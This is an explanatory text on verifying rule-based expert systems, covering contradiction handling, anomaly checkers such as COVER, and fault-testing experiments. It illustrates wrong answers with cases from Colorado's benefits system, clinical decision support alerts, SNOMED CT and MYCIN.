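Horn rules and positive facts can never contradict each other, because they are all true when every simple statement is true.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. If a faulty set of Horn rules derives both "amoxicillin may be given to Ann" and "amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann", the knowledge base is still consistent, because nothing in it connects the two predicates. To make them conflict, a developer has to add a constraint:

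MayBeGiven(*d*, *p*) ∧ Unsafe(*d*, *p*) → false

A rule with a negative conclusion, such as "if the skin test is negative, the patient is not allergic", also makes contradictions possible. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, use the term "impermissible set" for a combination that experts have declared impossible, such as a patient who is male and pregnant. They note that experts needn't list all of these in advance, since a first round of checking often shows which are missing. But no program can report a combination as a conflict until someone declares it impossible.

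Rules that can conflict may also be consistent until a particular fact arrives. Zhang and Luqi give an example that includes these four rules:

- If P and Q, then A.
- If R and Q, then B.
- If A, then D.
- If B, then not D.

From the facts P and Q, the engine derives A and then D, without contradiction. If a user then enters R, the engine also derives B and "not D", so the knowledge base becomes contradictory even though the rules have not changed. Zhang and Luqi therefore want developers to test the rules against every fact that could legitimately arrive, as well as those now in memory.

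A developer can search a knowledge base for contradictions by using a theorem prover, a program that looks for proofs, to try to derive a statement that is always false. Because first-order logic is only semi-decidable, the search may never end if the knowledge base is consistent.

The method has nevertheless worked on a large scale. Álvez, Lucio and Rigau used theorem provers to find contradictions in SUMO, a large hand-written ontology, while producing Adimen-SUMO, a version for first-order provers. Ordinary testing can easily miss such contradictions. If developers test an ontology only with questions whose answer should be yes, a contradiction will never make a test fail, because a contradictory knowledge base entails every expected answer. Developers also need questions whose answer should be no.

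### Living with a conflict

Developers sometimes can't remove a conflict, or don't want to. Preece notes in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* that when two experts contradict each other, an organisation may want to keep both opinions, because the disagreement can reveal how the organisation applies its knowledge. Logicians and developers have devised several ways to keep reasoning while a conflict is unresolved.

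One approach is to divide the knowledge base into separate, internally consistent contexts, as Cyc does with its "microtheories". The family doctor's letter could go into one context and the hospital's test results into another. A contradiction between them then can't cause an explosion, because no derivation uses statements from both contexts. However, this separation also blocks useful derivations. If the letter also records that Ann takes a blood thinner, and the rule about blood thinners is in the hospital's context, the engine will miss the interaction unless someone has written a rule for moving statements between contexts.

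The hospital could also resolve conflicts by setting priorities. If it decides that a skin test outranks a letter, the engine ignores the letter whenever the two conflict. This gives a definite answer, which is right if the ranking is right. But conclusions are no longer permanent, since a new test result can make the engine withdraw them, and someone has to maintain the ranking.

In many rule-based systems the ranking is the order of the rules in a file. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, describe a pair of rules from DMS1, a system Bell Canada used to diagnose equipment faults. One rule applies when four warning lamps are lit and calls for replacing two groups of cards at each of two locations. The other applies when the first three of those lamps are lit and differs in calling for only one group to be replaced at the second location. When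 all four lamps are lit, both rules apply. The system gave the right advice because the software chose rules in file order and the four-lamp rule came first. Nothing in the rules recorded this dependence, so a programmer who sorted the file differently could have changed the advice without noticing. The developers could have removed the dependence by adding "and the fourth lamp is not lit" to the second rule, but they decided against it because it would have made the rules more complex.

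A more cautious approach accepts only the answers that hold in every repair of the knowledge base. A repair is what remains after deleting just enough facts to make it consistent. Ann's records have two repairs, one without the fact from the letter and one without the fact from the test. "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" is in both, so the engine can still use it. "Amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann" follows in only one, so the engine doesn't report it.

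Any answer that holds in all repairs is guaranteed to be true if the rules are true and at least one repair contains only true statements, because that repair entails the answer. However, the engine no longer warns about Ann, and if it treats the missing warning as "not unsafe", it will recommend the drug. The number of repairs also doubles with each independent conflict of this kind, so twenty patients with one conflict each would mean 2^20 repairs, or about a million. An engine therefore needs a way to avoid examining them one by one.

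Paraconsistent logics block explosion by changing the logic itself. In one version, a statement may be true, false, or both. Suppose A, "Ann is allergic to penicillins", is both, and B, "Bea has malaria", is only false. Then "A or B" is true because A is true, and "not A" is true because A is also false, but B is false. Step 4 of the explosion can therefore lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so it is invalid in this logic.

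Doctors need that step. If Ann's record shows an allergy to penicillins or sulfonamides, and a reliable test rules out penicillins, the doctor should conclude that she is allergic to sulfonamides. The logic no longer permits this. Even modus ponens fails if "if A then B" is read in the classical way as "not A or B", because deriving B from A is then the same forbidden step. Designers of such logics usually add another kind of "if ... then" so that rules still work. An engine built on such a logic would derive both "unsafe" and "not unsafe" for Ann, but would conclude nothing about Bea from that contradiction.

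None of these methods can establish whether Ann is allergic. For a prescribing system, contexts and priorities seem the riskiest because they can hide the conflict from the doctor, who is best placed to order another test. Finding the conflict before the system goes into use is better still.

### Four kinds of anomaly

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated specification. For rule-based systems, much of it consists of searching the rules for suspicious patterns, called anomalies, without running the system on real cases. Preece and colleagues distinguish four types. Two rules are enough to illustrate each one:

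| Anomaly | Example | What is suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A professor with tenure is a member of the faculty. A professor is a member of the faculty. | The rule about tenure never adds a conclusion. |
| Ambivalence | A teaching assistant is staff. An enrolled teaching assistant is a student. | The experts have declared that nobody is both staff and student. |
| Circularity | Anyone with a degree is a graduate. Any graduate has a degree. | An engine may go from one rule to the other forever. |
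| Deficiency | A small item has a low cost. A large item has a high cost. | The system has no cost for a medium-sized item. |

The definitions use the same notion of entailment as the rest of the subject. If K is the set of rules, a rule R is redundant when the other rules already entail it:

K − {R} ⊨ R

K is ambivalent if, for some permitted input E, K ∪ E entails every member of an impermissible set. It is deficient if some permitted input leads to no final conclusion, and circular if a chain of its rules can lead back to its starting point.

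An anomaly may have several possible causes. In the redundancy example, the developer may have entered a harmless special case. The general rule may also be wrong because only tenured professors count as faculty. Or the developer may have forgotten a different second condition that the general rule should have had, in which case the redundancy is a symptom of missing knowledge. A program can find the redundant pair, but it can't determine which explanation is correct.

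A checker can find some misspellings in a similar way. Preece and colleagues describe a rule that concludes someone is a "PROFESOR". No other rule uses that word, and nobody has declared it as an output of the system, so a checker can report that the rule's conclusion is useless.

### From pairs of rules to chains

In 1982, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe at Stanford built what is generally considered the first such checker, for ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. Their Rule Checker Program arranged the rules in tables, with a row for each rule and a column for each item of data. Within a table, it compared every pair of rules for redundancy and conflict. To find missing rules, it checked whether any rule covered each combination of values.

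A knowledge base of *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 10,000 rules, that makes

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000.

At a million comparisons per second, a computer would finish the comparisons in under a minute. Looking for missing combinations takes much more computation, because a table with *k* items of data, each with *v* possible values, has *v*^*k* combinations. ONCOCIN's developers had already divided its rules into contexts, which kept the tables small. This doesn't work for every system. Preece and colleagues had two knowledge bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules would have ended up in the same table.

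CHECK, a program the Lockheed Corporation developed in 1985, compared the conditions of each pair of rules, then their conclusions, and finally the conclusions of each rule with the conditions of the others. The last comparison shows which rules can feed into which, so the program could also detect loops. But it detected a conflict only when two rules had exactly the same conditions. It would miss the conflict between "if P and Q, then R" and "if Q, then not R", which contradict each other whenever P and Q are both true.

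Both programs compared rules two at a time, so neither could find the clash between D and "not D" in Zhang and Luqi's example, which involves four rules. Checking every set of four would be impractical, because 10,000 rules form about 4 × 10^14 such sets, which would take 13 years to check at a million per second. Later tools followed the connections between rules instead.

EVA, also from Lockheed, used a theorem prover. To look for conflicts, it started from a forbidden combination, in this case "D and not D", and worked backward, assuming any input it needed. Here it would arrive at P, Q and R, the inputs that produce the contradiction. To test whether a rule was redundant, EVA removed it and tried to prove it from the remaining rules. Take three rules: every professor has a PhD, everyone with a PhD is a graduate, and every professor is a graduate. EVA removed the last rule and assumed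 that an invented person was a professor. The other two rules imply that this person has a PhD and is therefore a graduate, so the removed rule is redundant.

EVA could translate rules from several commercial languages, but Preece and colleagues found only toy examples in its developers' papers. Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that by then Lockheed had stopped developing EVA and nobody was using it.

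KB-Reducer, which Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked forward from the inputs. For each possible conclusion, it computed a label, which lists the smallest sets of inputs that lead to that conclusion. In the four-rule example, the label for D is {P, Q} and the label for "not D" is {Q, R}. The program then compared the labels of conflicting conclusions. Here it would report a potential contradiction, because nobody has declared that P, Q and R cannot occur together.

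KB-Reducer took ten hours of computing time to check a knowledge base of 570 rules, for which it generated 35,000 sets of inputs. In the worst case the number of sets is 3^*n* for *n* inputs, since each input can be present, absent or irrelevant. With 25 inputs that is about 850 billion. Ginsberg argued that the worst case would rarely occur, because somebody would have to write rules that distinguish all those combinations. Experience at Boeing supports him so far. Engineers there ran a later version on seven of the company's systems, and none came close to the worst case. They found a variety of faults, but the tool still needed a great deal of computing, and they wanted a version that would recheck only what had changed.

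COVER, developed by Preece and others at Concordia University, checks rules in three stages, from fastest to slowest. It first checks whether every condition and conclusion connects to something, which takes time proportional to the number of rules. It then compares pairs of rules, and finally examines whole chains of rules, which in the worst case takes exponential time. The first stage takes a few minutes, so a developer can run it after adding a handful of rules and save the last, which often takes several hours, for major revisions. It also makes sense to correct conflicting pairs first, because each one produces a conflict in every chain that passes through it.

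To shorten its search for missing rules, COVER combines only inputs that the existing rules already connect. It also starts with the smallest combinations, so that it doesn't report every larger case containing a gap it has already found. For a knowledge base with 162 rules and 16 items of data, each with six values, it generated 168,000 combinations. The 1982 checker's method would have needed 6^16, or about 2.8 trillion (the paper prints a higher figure, apparently by mistake). For another knowledge base, with 49 items of three values each, COVER generated 11,000 combinations instead of 3^49, or about 2.4 × 10^23.

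The first shortcut can cause COVER to miss gaps in the rules that matter for safety. If no rule connects a patient's kidney function with the dose of a drug, COVER may never test that combination and so may not detect that a rule is missing. Preece regards this as a fundamental limitation of all such tools, because they can inspect only the existing knowledge base, not facts about the real world. The alternative, treating any inputs as possibly related, produces long lists of meaningless "missing" rules for the developer to read.

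### What COVER found in working systems

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five knowledge bases built for real applications. Three were in daily use, and two had been built as demonstrations. The developers considered all five finished: they had tested them on many cases and delivered them to their users. *Building the Right System Right* lists the anomalies for four of the systems, where "objects" are rules or their equivalent:

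| System | Purpose | Objects | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | Diagnosing faults in NASA equipment | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAPES | Recommending adhesive tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| DISPLAN | Planning health care in the UK | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 | Diagnosing faults at Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

That makes 118 anomalies in 1,865 objects. The number of anomalies doesn't simply increase with system size. DISPLAN has about 16 per 100 objects, while DMS1, the largest system, has fewer than two. Preece and Shinghal suggest this may be because only DISPLAN made much use of variables, and a rule with variables covers many cases that its developer may not have thought of.

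One conflict in DISPLAN involves two rules for homeless patients. The first sets the item "going home" to "no", and the second sets every item in the list of home assessments to "irrelevant". Both rules look sensible, but "going home" is in that list, so the system derives two different values for an item that can have only one. To spot this by hand, a reader would have to remember the contents of the list while reading the second rule.

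In the NASA system, COVER found a rule that could never apply. The rule was supposed to report a failure of the automatic attitude hold, which keeps the equipment from rotating, but it required the attitude hold to be off while the gyroscope was on, a combination the developers had declared impossible. It should have required the attitude hold to be on. With this error, even an inference engine that worked correctly would never have produced the warning.

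Many of the anomalies turned out to be real errors, which the developers then corrected. Preece and Shinghal also identify three sources of false alarms:

- Some redundant pairs were deliberate, with a specific rule placed before a general one, as in the lamp rules of DMS1.
- Some loops were deliberate too, and the engine had a way of getting out of them.
- Some "missing" rules were for situations in which the system was meant to do nothing, or which could not arise. In DMS1, COVER asked for a rule covering a technician who had not found a blown fuse but had replaced it anyway.

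These false alarms mostly arise because the developers wrote parts of their systems as instructions, relying on the order in which the software would run them, while COVER treats every rule as a statement. Researchers have tried to verify rules as instructions by proving that a system can never reach a forbidden state. According to Preece, most of these attempts dealt with toy problems such as noughts and crosses, and even those took great effort.

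The quickest checks were the most useful. The first stage of COVER took little time to run and found anomalies that were very likely to be errors. The more computationally demanding checks on chains of rules were practical in all five systems because the chains were short. Preece and Shinghal suspect that short chains are typical, but acknowledge that the five systems are not a representative sample. Developers would most need help with knowledge bases that have long chains of reasoning, but these might be much harder to check.

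### How many faults escape

COVER's results show what a checker can find in a finished system, but not how many errors it misses, because nobody knows how many those systems contained. To measure this, researchers have deliberately put faults into a knowledge base and counted how many they could find. Preece reviews several of these experiments.

In one experiment at the research company SAIC, developers and subject experts looked for planted faults in two systems for the nuclear power industry. Groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many faults as groups who only read the rules, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. But even with people interpreting the tool's reports, the groups that used VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, found only 59% of the faults.

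Another experiment, at the University of Savoie, used three altered versions of a real 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace faults. One tool checked for redundancy and conflict, another checked for missing rules, and a third generated test cases. Together they found at least 61% of the faults in each version. Fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, which supports using several. But three versions of one system are too few for firm statistics.

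Test cases can catch errors that leave no anomaly, such as a rule that names the wrong drug. Researchers at the University of Minnesota planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. A simple checker that could only compare pairs of rules found 38% of the faults introduced in the specification, 27% of those in the design and 19% of those in the programming. Test cases based on what the system was supposed to do found 75%, 92% and 62%, respectively. The comparison favors testing, because the system was small enough to test on every possible input and the checker was much weaker than COVER.

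Larger systems can't be tested so thoroughly. A system with 30 yes/no inputs has

2^30 = 1,073,741,824

possible cases. A computer that handled a million per second would run them all in about 18 minutes. But someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, and an expert who spent one minute on each case would need more than 2,000 years. Every ten further inputs multiply the number of cases by about a thousand, and with 60 inputs even the computer would need more than 36,000 years.

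Testers therefore choose a sample. They can group inputs that the system should treat alike and try one from each group, for example testing one penicillin to represent them all. This can miss an error that affects only part of a group, such as one penicillin filed under the wrong class. Testers can also choose cases that together use as many rules as possible. The share of rules used at least once is called the test coverage. In the Savoie experiment it reached at most 46%, because generating more cases would have taken too much computing time.

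Even full coverage would leave a lot untested. A single case about Ann and amoxicillin exercises rule 1 of the prescribing system, but it doesn't test the rule on thousands of other drugs and patients. Tests chosen to exercise the existing rules also can't target a rule that nobody has written.

Preece concludes that the evidence on all these methods is sparse, since the experiments used different tools, different kinds of system and different planted faults. *Validation of knowledge-based systems* (2015) reports that research in the field had declined drastically over the previous decade, so more evidence may not come soon.

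Better tools would find more anomalies, but a knowledge base with no anomalies can still be false. Consistency only requires that the statements could all be true together in some situation, not necessarily the real one. Suppose someone enters amoxicillin in the prescribing system as a macrolide, a different class of antibiotic, instead of a penicillin. COVER would report nothing, because no rule becomes redundant, no two conclusions clash, and there is no loop or missing case. But the engine can no longer derive that amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann, and rule 2 recommends it to her.

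## How can valid reasoning give wrong answers?

Suppose someone files amoxicillin, a penicillin, as a macrolide, and the prescribing system recommends it to Ann, who is allergic to penicillin. The system's inference engine has worked correctly. Because the engine is sound, a false conclusion must rest on at least one false premise. The soundness proof doesn't identify that premise, which may be an assumption that nobody wrote down.

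The content of a knowledge base can go wrong in five main ways:

| Fault | Example | What the engine derives |
|---|---|---|
| A false rule | A developer writes that amoxicillin treats every throat infection. Bea's infection is viral. | Bea may be given amoxicillin, which won't help her. |
| A missing exception | No rule covers drugs that interact with a patient's other medicines. | Bea may be given a drug that interacts with her blood thinner. |
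| A missing or wrong input | A clerk enters Ann's allergy under Bea's name. | Ann may be given amoxicillin, and it is unsafe for Bea. |
| A word with two readings | A nurse records nausea after penicillin as an "allergy". The developer meant an immune reaction. | Amoxicillin is unsafe for a patient who could take it. |
| A question outside the field | A vet asks about a guinea pig with a streptococcal infection. Penicillins can kill guinea pigs. | The guinea pig may be given amoxicillin. |

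A reviewer who reads the derivations can spot the false rule about throat infections. The errors involving the interacting drug, Ann's misfiled allergy and the guinea pig are harder to spot, because every written line that leads to "may be given" can be true. The false premise is that the drug is not unsafe, which negation as failure adds silently. In the nausea case, the nurse and the developer could both read "allergic to penicillins" and accept it, because neither knows what the other means by it.

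### How doubt adds up

Developers are rarely certain of a premise. Suppose that a derivation leads from premises P₁ to Pₙ to a conclusion C. Since C can be false only if some premise is false, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances,

Pr(C is false) ≤ Pr(P₁ is false) + ... + Pr(Pₙ is false).

This bound is associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams. With 20 premises that are each 99% probable, the right-hand side is 20 × 1% = 20%, so the bound guarantees only that C is at least 80% probable. The probability falls to 80% only in the worst case, in which no two premises are false together and any false premise makes C false.

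If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 premises are true is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The conclusion is at least that probable, and may be more so, because it can be true even if a premise is false. For example, Ann might not be allergic to penicillins, but amoxicillin might still be unsafe for her because of another medicine she takes.

| Premises in the derivation | Each 99% probable: bound | Each 99%: all true, if independent | Each 99.9% probable: bound | Each 99.9%: all true, if independent |
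|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 80% | 81.8% | 98% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 90% | 90.5% |

Long derivations are as valid as short ones, but they need more reliable premises. If a conclusion depends on 20 equally reliable premises, the bound guarantees that it is correct in 99% of cases only if each premise is wrong in at most one case in 2,000.

The size of the knowledge base doesn't affect the calculation. If one statement in a thousand is false, a knowledge base of 50,000 statements contains about 50 false ones. An answer that uses 12 of the statements is still at least 98.8% probable, if those 12 are no more likely to be false than average.

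The probability that matters for a rule is the probability that it holds in the case where the derivation applies it. Rule 1 is false in general if even one allergic patient can safely take one drug in the class, but the derivation about Ann needs it to hold only for Ann, amoxicillin and penicillins.

Unwritten premises add doubt too. Suppose that Ann's record shows no allergy, and the engine derives that she may be given amoxicillin from her infection, the fact that amoxicillin treats it, and rule 2. If each of these three premises is 99% probable, they contribute 3% of doubt. The derivation also assumes that Ann has no unrecorded reason to avoid the drug. If 5% of patients with a blank record do have one, the total doubt is 8%, and the guarantee falls to 92%. Most of the doubt then comes from an assumption that the derivation doesn't list.

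Several separate derivations can make a conclusion much safer. Two derivations of the same statement might each have 20 premises that are 99% probable, with no premise in common. The conclusion can be false only if both derivations contain a false premise. If all the errors are independent, each derivation has about an 18% chance of containing one, and the chance that both do is 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3%. The conclusion is therefore at least about 97% probable. But derivations about the same patient usually share a premise, such as the assumption that the record is Ann's. If that assumption is 99% probable, further derivations from the same record can't raise the guarantee above 99%.

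Errors that occur together can help or hurt. Suppose the only possible error is that staff open the wrong record, which happens in 1% of cases and makes all 20 premises false. The conclusion is still at least 99% probable. But deriving it a second time from the same record does not make it more probable.

### One false rule, thousands of wrong answers

A wrong fact about Ann mostly affects Ann. A wrong rule affects everyone it applies to, and an engine applies it with perfect consistency.

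Colorado had this problem after it launched the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) in September 2004 to determine who qualifies for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes) and other benefits. State programmers wrote the eligibility rules into decision tables, and a private company, EDS, built the engine that applied them, so the rules were separate from the engine, as in an expert system. According to Citron's 2008 law article *Technological Due Process*, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the tables between the launch and April 2007.

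One of these rules denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer under income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorized. "Not eligible" follows validly from that rule and a patient's true income. Another rule turned away pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". A third stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Errors also favored some applicants, such as college students who received food stamps without working the required 20 hours a week.

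Before the launch, about 2.9% of Colorado's food stamp decisions were wrong. In 2005 the figure was 7.4%, compared with 5.5% nationally. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases they sampled. These figures don't separate wrong rules from wrong data, but Citron attributes many of the system's errors to rules that programmers had translated incorrectly. Her count of 900 false rules is based on release notes for the decision tables, which record corrections, so it probably leaves out false rules that nobody had noticed.

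Formalising the rules was hard for the programmers, since few people know both programming and benefits law. Federal law, for example, limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions, which refer to still others. Citron warns that a programmer may be tempted to write down only the three-month limit. The engine would then validly derive that everyone protected by an exception should be cut off. Colorado tried CBMS in a few counties for only twenty days before using it statewide, and EDS did not test whether the rules matched the policy.

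Other states had similar trouble. According to a class action that Citron cites, California's system cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people because they hadn't had an annual review, though no law required them to have one. Texas auditors tested their state's system on six food stamp cases, and it got four wrong. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers who put wrong rules into benefits systems mostly did so by mistake or inattention.

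Someone can at least check the rules for benefits against the text of the law, but medicine has no complete list of exceptions. Szolovits and Pauker's *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* describes a patient with two diseases, one of which raises the level of an ion in the blood while the other lowers it. The two effects may cancel out, so that the blood test is normal. A rule that links either disease to an abnormal level is right for patients who have only that disease but wrong for this one. Treatment creates the same problem, because doctors often give a drug to compensate for what a disease does to the body.

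Developers could write a separate rule for each combination, but 500 diseases form 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triples. They could instead derive the joint effects from a model of how the body works. Szolovits and Pauker consider this impractical for much of medicine, because doctors don't understand the mechanisms well enough and can't collect the detailed measurements such models need.

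### Facts that never reach the rule

A correct rule can also have no effect, because the facts it needs never match its conditions. Many hospitals use clinical decision support, software that alerts doctors when a patient's record satisfies a rule. Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016). In one, an alert to monitor thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system.

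In logical terms, the rule concerned patients who take drug A, while the records now listed patients who take drug B. No statement connected the two codes, so the engine could not derive that these patients needed monitoring. The rule's medical content and the prescriptions were still correct. In another of the four cases, someone accidentally edited the rule for lead screening in children, and its alert stopped too.

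In the same study, the researchers surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital information systems, and 27 had seen at least one malfunction. Two-thirds had them at least once a year, according to Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems*. The survey was small and preliminary, and it counted organisations with a problem, so it can't show what share of alerts fail. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar patterns in different organisations and record systems. Common causes included updating code sets, upgrading software and moving rules from one computing environment to another.

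The 2016 study found that malfunctions often persist for long periods and that missing alerts are especially hard to detect. A doctor who gets a senseless alert can complain, but nobody notices a missing one unless they already know it should appear. A check like the first stage of COVER, which looks for conditions that don't connect to anything, might have found the obsolete amiodarone code if the hospital had run it against the current drug list after each change.

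### Words with two readings

Logic determines what follows from "allergic" but not what the word should mean. According to Shrobe, when researchers translated the British Nationality Act into logic, choosing the predicates was hard and experimental, and logic gave no guidance for it.

Anatomy shows what can go wrong. SNOMED CT is a large medical terminology that defines its categories in a description logic, so a program called a classifier can derive which categories fall under which others. To handle body parts, its developers used three categories for each part: the entire part, its pieces, and a "structure" category that covers both. Every finger structure is therefore an upper limb structure. This gives the right result for injuries, since a broken finger is an injury somewhere in the upper limb. But suppose that a developer uses the structure category to define amputations:

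1. An amputation of a finger is an amputation of a finger structure.
2. Every finger structure is an upper limb structure.
3. An amputation of an upper limb is any amputation of an upper limb structure.
4. So every amputation of a finger is an amputation of an upper limb.

The steps are valid, but line 3 is false as a surgeon would read it, because the developer needed "entire upper limb" and instead used the category that also includes parts of the limb.

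In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011) checked whether two practical applications could rely on SNOMED CT's hierarchies for a core list of medical problems. They found that SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen, and did not classify myocardial infarction (a heart attack) as ischemic heart disease. They concluded that their applications could not rely on the hierarchies in their existing form. Most of the problems they found were systematic, and some came from the general patterns the developers used to define whole groups of categories.

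*Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008) had also found that the terminology mixed "is a kind of" with other relations, mostly "is part of", and that such errors impede formal reasoning. Rector and colleagues call their study a preliminary "experiment of opportunity". It was not exhaustive, so it gives no overall error rate, and results from 2011 can't show how many of these errors remain.

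A doctor who reads that a foot artery is in the abdomen might recognize the mistake and ignore it, but a program can't. According to *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, the largest network for observational health data uses SNOMED CT as its standard terminology for diagnoses. If SNOMED CT leaves heart attacks out of the category of ischemic heart disease, a researcher who searches the records for that category will miss every patient whose record lists only a heart attack.

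### Questions outside the field

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives an example from MYCIN, which covered meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. If a user enters that the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy writes that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that.

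MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but it could not reason about illness or death. Even if "tetracycline kills this organism" and every premise behind it were true, MYCIN had no way to represent the doctor's question of how to keep the patient alive. MYCIN used certainty factors, but a purely logical system could fail in the same way.

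MYCIN did better with bacteria outside its vocabulary. Researchers came to understand *Legionella*, which causes Legionnaires' disease, only after the program was finished. MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" to new organisms, which was annoying but safe. The cholera case is more dangerous because MYCIN's vocabulary covered every word of the question, so nothing stopped the program from answering.

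McCarthy expects that a physician would know to treat the diarrhea as well. The experts he consulted disagreed about whether relying on the physician was enough. Some would have accepted selling MYCIN to doctors if someone kept its knowledge up to date, while others thought it was far from usable because it didn't recognise its own limits.

A developer could add a condition that restricts the system to blood infections and meningitis. This would prevent the cholera recommendation, but not a wrong answer about a blood infection with an unforeseen complication. Szolovits and Pauker ask how a program can recognise that a seemingly simple case isn't simple, without treating every case as complex.

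Szolovits and Pauker describe ABEL, a program that diagnosed disorders of the body's acids and salts using a model with five levels of detail. ABEL began at the simplest level and examined the case in more detail when new data contradicted its predictions, but almost any unexpected finding led it to use the most detailed level. Szolovits and Pauker thought this tolerable in such a narrow field but impractical for medicine in general. The method also needs a failed prediction to trigger the closer examination, and in the cholera example MYCIN made no prediction about the patient's survival that new data could contradict.

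### Tracing a wrong answer to a false statement

Supporters of explicit rules can reply that these faults are at least possible to find and correct one at a time. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*' *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, a textbook section, describes a method for doing so that requires no knowledge of how the engine works. The user only has to know what the symbols mean and which statements are true. For a system of Horn rules with a sound engine, the procedure is:

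1. Take a false statement that the engine derived, and look up the rule or fact it came from.
2. Ask the user whether each condition of the rule is true.
3. If a condition is false, go back to step 1 with that condition.
4. If all the conditions are true, the rule is false, because it leads from true conditions to a false conclusion. If the search reaches a stored fact, which has no conditions, that fact is false.

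Each round moves to an earlier line of the derivation, so the search always ends.

The textbook applies the procedure to a knowledge base about house wiring, in which someone has entered the wrong switch for one of the wires. The system derives that an unlit lamp is lit. The user asks how, and the system answers that the lamp works and has power. The second condition is false, so the user asks how the system derived it, and follows the current back through two wires. According to the last rule, a wire is live if another wire is live and switch 3 is up. Both conditions are true but the wire is dead, so the rule is wrong, and should have named switch 1 instead.

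The procedure is fast because the user can ignore most of the derivation. If every rule has three conditions and the derivation is six levels deep, it may rest on 3^6 = 729 stored facts. The user follows a single path through it and answers at most 18 questions.

A second procedure handles missing answers. It looks for a rule that should have produced the missing statement, finds one of that rule's conditions that is true but that the engine could not derive, and repeats the search with that condition. When amoxicillin is misfiled as a macrolide, the search starts from the missing statement "amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann", which Rule 1 should have produced. Ann's allergy is on record, so that condition is met, but the engine can't derive the other condition, "amoxicillin is a penicillin", even though it is true. No rule leads to that statement, so the procedure reports that someone needs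 to add it.

Adding the missing fact protects Ann, but the user should also remove the false entry "amoxicillin is a macrolide" from the knowledge base. As long as it remains, amoxicillin will look unsafe for anyone with a macrolide allergy.

#### When nobody knows all the rules

The textbook assumes that whoever debugs the system knows the intended meaning of every symbol and can tell whether each statement is true. Few people could do this for an entire benefits system. But the procedure checks one statement at a time, so different people can check different ones. In Colorado, an applicant could confirm her income, a caseworker could confirm her diagnosis, and a lawyer could say whether any law sets an income limit for cancer patients. None of them would need to know the other rules.

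This division of labor fails when people understand a word differently. If the nurse calls Bea "allergic" because penicillin made her feel sick, people following the procedure will accept the nurse's answer and conclude that rule 1 is wrong, although it is correct in the developer's sense of "allergic". Someone might then weaken a rule that protects other patients.

The search also can't begin until someone notices that an answer is wrong. In Colorado, California and Texas, eligibility workers reviewed the computer's decisions before finalising them, but many wrong decisions still got through. Citron attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. Applicants had more reason to object, but often lacked the information to do so. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System*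 (2025), a fact sheet from an antipoverty group, cites a 2023 state audit of Medicaid letters. More than 85% of the people denied benefits for failing to provide information never learned what information the state wanted.

Someone who knows that an answer is wrong still needs a record of the derivation to find the error. According to Citron, the Colorado and Texas systems kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind their decisions. People whom CBMS had wrongly turned down could not readily tell whether the error was in a rule or in their own data, which is what the debugging procedure is designed to determine.

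A false rule may take only a few minutes to retype, but an organisation can take far longer to correct it. A Denver newspaper reported on the problem with the cancer rule in May 2005, and the correction came in March 2007. In the meantime, eligibility workers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. Fictitious data can do lasting damage to a knowledge base. If a worker understates a patient's income to get past a false income limit, the record stays false after someone corrects the rule, and other rules may go on using it.

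Colorado still uses CBMS. Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that a moderately complex application can require a worker to go through 80 screens and copy data by hand between them, which makes wrong inputs more likely. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy describes a fault that left a woman with a high-risk pregnancy without coverage. A county worker identified the fault, but Deloitte, the current contractor, took at least two months to correct it. In 2024 the state had a backlog of 57 CBMS projects, which Deloitte estimated would take 175,500 to 250,000 hours, an average of roughly 3,000 to 4,400 hours each. The projects may include new features as well as repairs, so the backlog doesn't measure how many rules are false. 2026 legislation from the Colorado General Assembly calls for replacing the benefits technology with modular software, as part of a redesign due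 by July 2028.

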